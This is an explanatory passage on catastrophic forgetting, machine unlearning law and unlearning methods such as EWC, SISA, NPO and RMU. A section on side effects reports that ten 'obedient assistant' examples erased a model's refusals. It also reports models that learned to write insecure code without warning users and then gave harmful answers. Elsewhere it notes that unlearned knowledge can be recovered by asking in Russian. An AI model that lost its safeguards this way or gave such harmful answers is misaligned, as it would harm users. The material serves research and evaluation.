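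Such a check only compares the new text with its source, so it passes text that accurately repeats outdated information. Ten rephrasings of a page that gives the asylum payment as £8.86 would add ten passages with the old figure to the corpus, making it harder for a model to learn the new figure from the few pages that give it.

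## How fine-tuning erodes what a model could do

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so developers often update an existing one by training it further on new text or new tasks. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities, which researchers described in small neural networks as early as 1989.

### Interference between old and new

Forgetting occurs because a model uses the same weights for old and new data. A training step that reduces the error on new data can therefore increase the error on old data. Suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂. On an old task, its output is w₁, and the correct output is 1. On a new task, its output is w₁ + w₂, and the correct output is 4. Both weights start at 1, so the model gets the old task right and the new one wrong.

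Training on the new task alone reduces the squared error (w₁ + w₂ − 4)². The slope is the same for both weights, so every step raises them equally. The table uses a step size of 0.1.

| | w₁ | w₂ | Old answer (should be 1) | New answer (should be 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After one step | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| At the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A solution for both tasks | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

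The model had room for both tasks, but the new data gave no sign that the old task depended on w₁.

The classic remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It adds a penalty for changing weights that were important for the old task:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the error on the new task, θᵢ is a weight, θ*ᵢ is its value after the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ estimates how sharply the error on the old task rises when that weight moves. In the example, F is 2 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, so training leaves w₁ at 1 and raises w₂ to 3.

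Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Ordinary training ruined performance on earlier tasks. A penalty that protected all weights equally reduced the damage but left the network unable to learn the next task properly. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title as Kirkpatrick's. They also found that the network forgot much less with EWC, though it learned new tasks slightly less well.

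EWC stores two extra numbers for every weight, its old value and its importance. It also penalizes changes to each weight separately, which can make it miss a solution. Suppose the two-weight model learns the sum first, with both weights at 2, and then has to learn that w₁ should be 1. It could keep the sum at 4 by raising w₂ to 3, but the penalty holds w₂ at 2. With λ = 1, w₁ settles at 1.5 and the sum falls to 3.5, so both answers are wrong.

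### Replay and low-rank updates

Replay mixes old data into the new training data, so harm to an old task raises the training loss. In the two-weight example, this leads to the solution that works for both tasks. Replay requires extra computation and access to the old data, which the developers of most open models have not published.

A language model can generate a substitute for its pretraining data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing hardware. When they gave the original model only the marker that opens a text, it wrote documents that resembled this data, including one on the origins of Cinderella. During fine-tuning, they penalised the model for changing its next-token probabilities on such documents. This almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on three tests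 of science and general knowledge.

Replay works less well when a model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with six million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, mostly to see what would happen in that case. It could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with replay. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without this loss. Training small models on very large corpora may therefore make them harder to update later.

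Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits the update itself. It leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow dimension is 8, training adjusts about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory, and removing BA restores the original model. But a small update limits what the model can learn and can still change many answers. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues reported the tradeoff in the title, but Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more when they fine-tuned a model with 205 million weights on mathematics. They used one small model and a fixed, low learning rate, so their result shows only that LoRA does not guarantee less forgetting.

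### How much do language models forget?

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.1 to 7.1 billion weights on five tasks in sequence: simplifying text, holding empathetic dialogue, asking questions, explaining and writing headlines. Scores on general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension fell, although none of these tasks taught facts that contradicted the models' knowledge.

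The knowledge test, MMLU, has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 per cent. If a model guesses at random on some questions and gets the rest right, the share it gets right without guessing is (4a − 1)/3, where a is its accuracy. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) use this correction in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. The table applies it to Luo and colleagues' results, in per cent.

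| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Known before | Known after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-1.1B | 27.2 | 23.8 | 2.9 | 0 |
| BLOOMZ-7.1B | 33.1 | 25.6 | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 37.3 | 24.1 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 39.3 | 29.9 | 19.1 | 6.5 |

Luo and colleagues concluded that larger models forgot more. On this test, however, the smallest model already scored low before fine-tuning, and both BLOOMZ models fell to about the level of guessing. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that had already been fine-tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, forgot less than LLaMA did. This suggests that varied training offers some protection against later forgetting.

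Harmon and colleagues found much less forgetting in widely used models. They compared almost 30 models with the earlier versions they were trained from, using 12 benchmarks. They counted each question that a model answered correctly before the training and incorrectly afterwards, because learning one president's name does not make up for forgetting another's. They then subtracted the number of such changes they would expect from guessing. For example, on a four-option test with 60 per cent accuracy before and after, guessing would turn about 5 per cent of all answers from right to wrong.

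Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with larger losses on questions about culture and factual knowledge. Larger models tended to forget less. The difference from Luo and colleagues' results probably has more to do with the training than with the models' age or size, since training on five narrow tasks in a row is a harsher test than training on a commercial developer's usual mixture of data. Some of the apparent forgetting may also have been a failure to answer in the right format. For example, a model specialised in programming might say who was president of the United States and then continue with code, which made its answer hard to extract.

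### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning on given answers with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot model with seven billion weights on picking up a can. Both methods used the same prompts. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the models that had the best combinations of performance on new and old tasks.

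Supervised fine-tuning improved the models on the new task but weakened their earlier abilities, most sharply in mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning also improved on the new task, while their performance on earlier benchmarks stayed almost unchanged.

The researchers found that they could predict the amount of forgetting from how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

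KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) · log₂ [π₀(y)/π(y)]

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. The researchers averaged the result over the new task's prompts, so they needed no data from old tasks.

Their smallest experiment shows why two equally accurate models can differ in KL divergence. A network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so "4" and "6" are both right for a picture of a 4. Suppose it starts with probabilities of 60 per cent for "4", 20 per cent for "6" and 20 per cent for wrong answers, and training reduces the probability of wrong answers to 2 per cent. If "4" stays three times as likely as "6", the divergence is about 0.4 bits. If the training examples always give "6", and "4" falls to 1 per cent, the divergence is about 3.8 bits. Reinforcement learning tends to produce the smaller change because it samples answers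 the model already gives and makes the successful ones more likely.

In this small network, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights moved accounted for at most 58 per cent, and measures of change in internal vectors for at most 55 per cent. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent.

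Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the set of correct labels that would change the small network least. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from the answers a model learns to give, so supervised training can have it too. But they did not explain why a larger change on the new task should damage performance on old ones, and they did not test the largest models.

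Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar result in *Retaining by Doing*, using four Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights. Reinforcement learning often includes an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most of their tests. Using answers from the model being trained mattered more. Supervised training on answers collected once from the original model still caused substantial forgetting, while collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced it.

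Even correct examples can do harm if they also teach an arbitrary style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves that fitting the style of the examples can shift a simple classifier's boundary between right and wrong answers. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the relation between KL divergence and forgetting, so it does not test that relation further.

Harmon and colleagues found that the two methods caused similar forgetting in published models. Their comparison did not hold the training data constant, so it is weaker evidence about the methods themselves, but it suggests that the choice of method matters less in practice than in the controlled experiments. Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach a new fact, because a model that never produces the right answer cannot be rewarded for it.

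### When lost knowledge returns

A fall in accuracy can also overstate how much a model has forgotten. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10.

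To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers trained the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The two halves had no facts in common, so this training could not supply the missing answers. Accuracy on the second half returned to nearly 100 per cent for models from the first 150 steps of fine-tuning, and to 96 per cent for the model at the end. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. The model still held most of the facts but had lost the ability to use them for the task.

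They also compared remedies on these biographies. Every version in the table answered more than 99 per cent of the new questions correctly.

| Method | Accuracy on old questions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% |
| EWC | 13.5% |
| Replay of examples the model generated | 18.9% |
| Freezing the seven lowest layers and stopping early | 44.2% |
| Replay of 20 per cent of the old data | 76.9% |

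The generated examples helped little because many contained invented facts, so Marek and colleagues' success with general abilities may not extend to exact details. Freezing layers needs no old data, but freezing more of them slowed the learning of new facts.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They also used invented biographies, but the facts about the new people shared no answers with one group of old facts. Recall of that group collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined. Because the training included no old facts, the ones the model recalled again must have survived the collapse.

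The researchers divided the change in the scores of possible answers into two parts:

change = c + v

Here c is the average change for all old facts of the same kind, and v is the remainder for a particular fact. Suppose a model scores "Paris" at 8 and "Lyon" at 5 for an old question, and "Boston", one of the new answers, at 4. If training adds 6 to every new answer, "Boston" rises to 10 and the model gives it as the answer. "Paris" still ranks above "Lyon", so the model has kept the old fact even though it no longer gives it. Subtracting c removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

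Recovery depends on normalisation, which keeps the model's internal vectors at a fixed length. As the shared change grows, the parts of the vectors that distinguish one fact from another therefore shrink. The model eventually needs those parts to tell the new facts apart, so further training reduces the shared change and old answers reappear.

Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. Recall of old facts recovered during training when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers. They suggest the shared change remained useful for products because a product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the lost facts in this case too, while removing a random direction had no effect.

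A wrong answer after fine-tuning, or after developers deliberately make a model forget, is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer holds the fact. Some of the loss is real, however. The slow decline in Palit and colleagues' experiments came from changes to individual facts, and a model at full capacity may have to overwrite old information. Both studies of hidden facts used small models, so it is unknown how much knowledge is hidden and how much is lost in large commercial models.

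### Side effects of narrow fine-tuning

Safety training can also fail suddenly. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to make it identify as an absolutely obedient assistant. The model had refused every harmful request in their test before this fine-tuning, and it refused none afterwards. Training it on ten refusals then raised the refusal rate to about 99 per cent, so the model had apparently kept the ability to refuse.

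Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data are harmless. For this reason, Chen and colleagues included two safety tests in their measure of forgetting, although they trained their models only on following instructions, general knowledge and arithmetic. One plausible explanation is that ordinary training examples nearly always show an assistant doing what the user asks. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore need to repeat the safety tests, even if the documents are harmless.

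Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour well outside that task. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Forgetting alone does not easily explain this result, because the models had acquired a new tendency as well as losing an old restraint. A test limited to programming would have missed the harmful answers.

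## What removing knowledge means in law and in mathematics

Fine-tuning can remove knowledge from a model by accident, but some people want knowledge removed deliberately. People whose personal details were in the training text may want those details corrected or removed. Songwriters and publishers want models to stop reproducing their works. Developers and governments would like models to lack knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

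*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts have linked machine unlearning to European data protection law since about 2016 and later proposed it for copyright and safety. Data protection, copyright and safety require different things to be removed, and the mathematical definition of unlearning fits only some of these requirements.

### Personal data in the weights

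The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate. People can ask a company to correct data about them (Article 16) and, in many cases, to erase it (Article 17, the "right to be forgotten"). A company can correct or erase a record in a customer database, and it can delete a web page from its training data, but the GDPR has no specific rule for a model that has already learned from the page. Researchers often read Article 17 as covering the model too, but Bogen and colleagues describe this interpretation as still open to debate. They consider deleting a whole model at one person's request extreme, because the model also learned from thousands of other people's data.

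The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so it covers a model's weights only if they contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, addressed this question at Ireland's request. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets two conditions for calling a model anonymous. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or by accident. Both conditions take account of all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

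Some models, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice, cannot meet these conditions. For the rest, the authorities must decide case by case, using the company's evidence about how it selected its training data and how well the model resists attacks. The EDPB notes that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to reveal it.

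Whether a model still contains personal data matters greatly if the developer used that data unlawfully to train it. If the developer then makes the model anonymous, and running it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its later use. If the data remain in the model, the authorities must judge whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful. Another company that deploys the model should check how the developer obtained the data. Successfully removing the data could therefore allow continued use of a model that might otherwise have to be withdrawn.

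Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a discussion paper in July 2024. It argued that language models store no personal data, because they process text as fragments and keep only statistical relationships between them. On this view, people can demand correction or erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of the model itself. The EDPB rejected this as a general rule in its opinion, although a particular model may still qualify as anonymous. Geva and colleagues' experiments also count against the argument about fragments, since models recombine the pieces of a name and retrieve facts about the person.

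The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has used the duty of accuracy to challenge false statements by ChatGPT. In April 2024, it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, only block it, which would also have blocked other information about the person. In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint in Norway for a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The invented story included true details, such as his home town.

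Erasing training data would not necessarily help in such cases, because a hallucinated statement may never have appeared in the data. It could even cause new hallucinations. If a developer removes every mention of someone's birthday and retrains the model, the date becomes one of the missing facts in Kalai and colleagues' theorem, and a model that answers anyway will invent a date. The model would also have to learn to abstain to satisfy both accuracy and erasure.

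Enforcement has been uncertain. In their survey of machine unlearning, Xu and colleagues report that Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, and that the company later had the decision set aside in court.

### Are memorised lyrics a copy?

Copyright law raises a similar question about what the weights contain. GEMA, the German society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that ChatGPT could reproduce large parts of the lyrics almost exactly when asked a question as simple as "What is the chorus of the song?" with the title added. OpenAI argued that its models reflect statistical patterns and store no specific texts, and that users' prompts determine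 the output.

The Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. It held that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this memorisation was itself a copy under copyright law. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* explains that the court considered it irrelevant that the weights hold the lyrics as probability values, since the lyrics can still be retrieved. GEMA did not have to show where in the model the lyrics were. The court also refused to apply the exception for text and data mining, which it read as permitting copies only for analysis.

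A filter that blocks the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers would address only part of the infringement, because the copy in the weights would remain. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court accepted that developers cannot easily remove training data from a finished model, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringements. The law firm suggests that a provider may need to combine filters with licences or retrained future versions. The court dismissed a separate claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personal rights by attributing distorted lyrics to them.

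OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The company says the court misunderstood how models work, because models hold no copies of their training data that anyone could simply call up (Deutschlandfunk, *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten*, 2026). The appeal was still undecided on 31 July 2026, when the same Munich chamber ruled against Suno, an AI music generator (Rhein-Zeitung, *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*). The court found unlawful copies of six songs in Suno's training process, model and output (DATEV, *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*). That ruling was not final either.

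A week before the GEMA ruling, the English High Court had reached a different conclusion in Getty Images v Stability AI. It held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because the model did not store them. Getty later received permission to appeal on this point.

The two courts applied different laws, but their findings about storage can both be right. At the capacity Morris and colleagues measured, a model cannot hold most of its training text, and the same is plausibly true of most photographs in an image model's training data. Famous lyrics appear on many web pages, so a language model has many chances to memorise them. Whether a model contains a work may have to be decided separately for each work, by trying to extract it.

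### Exact and approximate unlearning

The mathematical definition of unlearning is based on whether the model could have come about without the data, not on what its weights contain. Exact unlearning must therefore produce the same distribution of models as retraining without that data.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, point out that the definition compares distributions because training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples. Two models can have different weights despite being trained on the same data, or the same weights despite being trained on different data. Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one therefore cannot prove that the data's influence is gone. The guarantee has to come from the procedure, so anyone relying on it must trust that the company followed the procedure correctly. Retraining from scratch without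 the data meets the definition automatically.

Chance also limits what retraining can prove in court. In American copyright law, a work created independently does not infringe, however similar it is. A developer might therefore retrain its model without a plaintiff's picture, get a similar image again, and argue that the picture did not cause the first image. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because other copies or imitations of the picture may remain in the training data. A plaintiff who points to a different result after retraining also faces a problem, because two models trained on identical data can give different outputs.

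Approximate unlearning allows a small difference between the two distributions, usually measured by two numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models, it requires

Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. If both numbers are 0, unlearning is exact. If δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, no outcome is more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other. Someone who receives one of the two models at random could then identify the procedure correctly at most 52.5 per cent of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. At ε = 1, the limit is 73 per cent. A δ above 0 permits a small additional difference, even for outcomes that would never occur under the other procedure.

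The formula comes from differential privacy, which limits the influence of each record during training. Bourtoule and colleagues explain that this is not exact unlearning because each record can still have a small influence, and if no record had any, the model would have learned nothing. Methods with a proven ε and δ mostly apply to simpler models, while those used on language models usually lack such a proof.

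### Retraining one part at a time

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a scheme called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) that achieves exact unlearning at a lower cost than full retraining:

1. The company divides the training data at random into equal parts, called shards, and puts each record in only one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and these models exchange no information.
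3. It divides each shard into slices and adds them to the training one at a time, saving the weights before each new slice.
4. When a user sends a request, all the models answer and the system returns the majority's choice.

To delete a record, the company removes it from its shard, restores the weights saved before training on the slice that contained the record, and retrains that shard's model from there. The other models never received the record, so they can stay as they are.

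With 20 shards, one deletion requires retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. Slicing the shards reduces the remaining computation by at most a third on average, because the later stages of training include all the earlier slices and take the longest. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, a single deletion takes about 3.4 per cent of the computation needed for full retraining, compared with 5 per cent without slices.

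The saving shrinks when a company collects requests and handles them together. A given shard escapes one random deletion with a probability of 1 − 1/S, where S is the number of shards, and escapes K of them with a probability of (1 − 1/S)^K. The share of the system that needs retraining, leaving slices aside, is therefore about

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

For 20 shards, this gives:

| Deletions in one batch | Shards affected, on average | Share of the system retrained |
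|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Twenty deletions affect only about 13 shards because some fall in the same shard. If the company handled them one by one, it would retrain 20 shards, as much work as training the whole system again. Waiting to handle them together takes less computation, but the law limits the delay. California's privacy law, for example, allows 45 days, which a company can extend to 90.

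In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining. The share of images for which the right category was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each model had seen too few examples of each category.

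The researchers reduced such losses by starting each model from one already trained on public images. On a different set of photographs split into ten shards, the top-five score then fell by less than one point. However, deleting a record from a shard does not remove the influence of the images used to train the starting model, so the guarantee no longer covers all the data.

The guarantee also assumes that people's deletion requests do not depend on the models they have seen, according to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021). If people ask for deletion because a model revealed something about them, their requests depend on the results of earlier training, including how the company happened to divide the data. The models left after those deletions may differ systematically from freshly trained ones. The paper shows how to restore a guarantee by choosing the shards independently of one another,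 so that a record can be in several shards or none.

### Why language models are a poor fit

A developer has to choose SISA before training begins and, as Bogen and colleagues point out, cannot apply it to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Even with 20 shards, retraining one would be expensive at this scale, and 50 slices per shard would mean saving 1,000 sets of weights.

Splitting the data would also make the system less knowledgeable. A fact that appears on a single page would reach only one of the 20 models, and the other 19 could outvote it. All 20 models would have to run for every token generated.

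A request to a language model's developer seldom concerns a single record. If a song's lyrics appear on 60 web pages scattered at random among 20 shards, removing them affects about 19 shards, as the table shows, so retraining only the affected shards saves almost nothing. The developer must also find all 60 pages, although large collections of web text have no index of the people and works they contain. Search software makes mistakes, and some cases require judgment. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's pictures should cover family photographs, or photographs with the person only in the background.

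### Data, knowledge and output

Even perfect retraining may not give people what they asked for. Bogen and colleagues add to the distinction between removal and suppression a second one, between training records and latent information, which is the patterns a model learns across many records. A request can therefore be to delete data, delete knowledge or prevent an output, and a method that achieves one aim can fail at the others.

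Excluding data from training does not always prevent a model from generating what the data contained. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which excluded unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. But the licensed pictures included people's own photographs of the character, and the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. A model may also generate a particular phone number by chance, even if the number was not in its training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

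Removing more data reduces this risk but damages the model. To be sure that a model could not draw Spiderman, a developer might have to remove comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. The model may also lose more than the developer intended, and leaving out some facts can change its answers to questions that seem unrelated.

A filter blocks an output but leaves the data and the knowledge in place. The company may even have to keep them, because a program that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him. Fine-tuning a model not to answer can also leave the knowledge in place. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) could often still recover invented personal details from models after unlearning.

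Which aim matters depends on the complaint. If someone objects that a company used their data without consent, retraining without the data may be enough, even if the model can still guess facts about them from what it learned about similar people. If they object to the guesses, for instance about their health, deleting their records will not help. In other cases, the law only requires preventing the output. In 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google had to hide certain search results from users in the EU. The ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data.

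Dangerous knowledge is especially hard to remove by deleting data. A developer can remove a document that describes the structure of the smallpox virus, but a model can work out formulas for some toxic molecules from school chemistry. Removing all school chemistry would make the model far less useful. A user can also put missing information back by pasting a recipe for a toxic substance into the prompt, and the model may then be able to explain the difficult steps as though the developer had removed nothing.

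## Methods that try to erase knowledge from the weights

Developers who want to remove something from a language model usually fine-tune it instead of retraining it. Xu and colleagues write the goal of most such methods as a combined loss:

L = λ₁ · L_forget + λ₂ · L_retain

L_forget falls as the model stops producing the content of the forget set, L_retain rises if the model gets worse on the retain set, and the two λ coefficients set how much each term counts. The methods differ mainly in L_forget. They usually lack a formal guarantee, so researchers have to test each one.

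### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent raises the training loss, −log p, on the forget set, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. It is meant to undo what the model learned from the forget set by reversing the training steps.

The problem with gradient ascent is the size of its steps. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent lowers the logit of the token to be forgotten with a gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.999 at p = 0.001. The method therefore starts slowly on the text the model predicts most confidently and takes its largest steps when the token is already very unlikely. It also has no natural stopping point, because the loss it increases, −log p, has no maximum.

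In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to remove facts about fictitious authors from a model. The model's usefulness quickly dropped to zero and it began to write gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. Its behaviour on the forget set came closer to that of a retrained model only briefly.

A forget set also contains much ordinary language. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) gives the example of a passage in which Harry introduces himself with "My name is". Making "Harry" less likely as the next word would damage the model's general knowledge of how people introduce themselves. In a sentence about Harry's two best friends, making "Ron" less likely would leave "Hermione" as the top answer.

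The usual remedy is to train on the retain set at the same time. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Another version penalises changes in the model's predictions on the retain set, measured by KL divergence from the original model. Both limit the damage, but they protect only the abilities that the retain set covers.

### Negative preference optimisation

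Zhang and colleagues changed the forget loss itself, so that the push weakens as the forgotten text becomes unlikely. For a forget-set answer y to a prompt x, negative preference optimisation (NPO) minimises the average of

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where r = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives the whole answer, π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability, and β is a positive setting. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight:

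w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and the step is the same as in gradient ascent. Suppose the original model gave an answer a probability of 0.8 and training has reduced it to 0.08. Then r is 0.1, and at β = 1 the step is 18 per cent as large as in gradient ascent.

| r | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
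| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.40 |

As β approaches 0, every weight approaches 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues derived the formula from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, by keeping only the rejected answers. They show in theory that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

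It can still collapse, so developers combine it with a retain term. Xu and colleagues report that in Zhang and colleagues' tests, raising the weight of that term at first improved both usefulness and forgetting, but raising it further made forgetting worse.

The weight w also depends on the length of the answer, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token becomes half as likely, r is about one in a thousand for an answer of 10 tokens, and with β = 0.1, w is 0.67. For an answer of 50 tokens, w is only 0.06, although each token's probability has also halved. To avoid this, a later variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and averages over the tokens.

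### Training on substitute answers

Gradient ascent and NPO make certain text less likely but don't specify what the model should produce instead. Eldan and Russinovich supplied a replacement by estimating, for each token in the Harry Potter books, what a model that had never read them would predict, and then fine-tuning Llama 2 7B to make those predictions.

They made the estimates in two ways and combined them. The first was to train a copy of the model further on the books, which raised the scores of tokens connected with Harry Potter. They then subtracted the increase:

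v_generic = v_original − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_original)

Here each v is a list of scores for all possible next tokens, v_reinforced comes from the copy, and α sets the strength of the correction. The correction did not help where the original model already gave a name a probability close to 1.

For the second, they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive expressions from the books with ordinary replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Jon" for "Harry". They ran the original model on the text with these replacements and used its predictions as the labels for the unaltered text. This taught the model to continue a sentence about Harry as it would one about Jon.

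The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for pretraining. After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22 per cent to zero. Across seven standard tests, the largest loss of accuracy was 2.3 percentage points.

But the new answers were often false. The fine-tuned model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director". A plausible substitute can turn something the model knew into a hallucination, which would be a poor result for someone who asked a company to remove their data. The method also suits fiction with many invented names better than other writing, and Eldan and Russinovich expected it to have limitations with non-fiction and textbooks.

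The knowledge also remained in the model. *The Boy Who Survived*, a 2024 reply, argued that removing knowledge of Harry Potter was harder than reported, and *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that the model readily gave facts about the characters when asked in Russian.

Developers can also use "I don't know" as the substitute answer. This avoids the invented biography but may only suppress the answer.

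### Redirecting internal vectors

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the vectors inside the model instead of its output. It has two loss terms, both based on the vectors at one chosen layer:

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is a token's vector in the model being trained, h₀ is that token's vector in the original model, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets the length of the target vector. The first term pushes the vectors for all forget-set text towards the same meaningless point, which leaves little usable information for later layers. The second term keeps the vectors for other text close to their original values.

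The main test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge that helps in making weapons or attacking computers. It does not measure whether someone could carry out an attack. According to Xu and colleagues, RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on biology and computer security while largely preserving its general knowledge. The outcome depends on which layer is chosen, on c, and on how well the retain set covers harmless text about related subjects.

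### Editing single facts

An editor changes one association, such as the city of the Space Needle. If a feed-forward matrix W turns the key k for "Space Needle" into a value v = Wk, the simplest edit that produces a new value v* is

W′ = W + (v* − v)kᵀ / (k·k)

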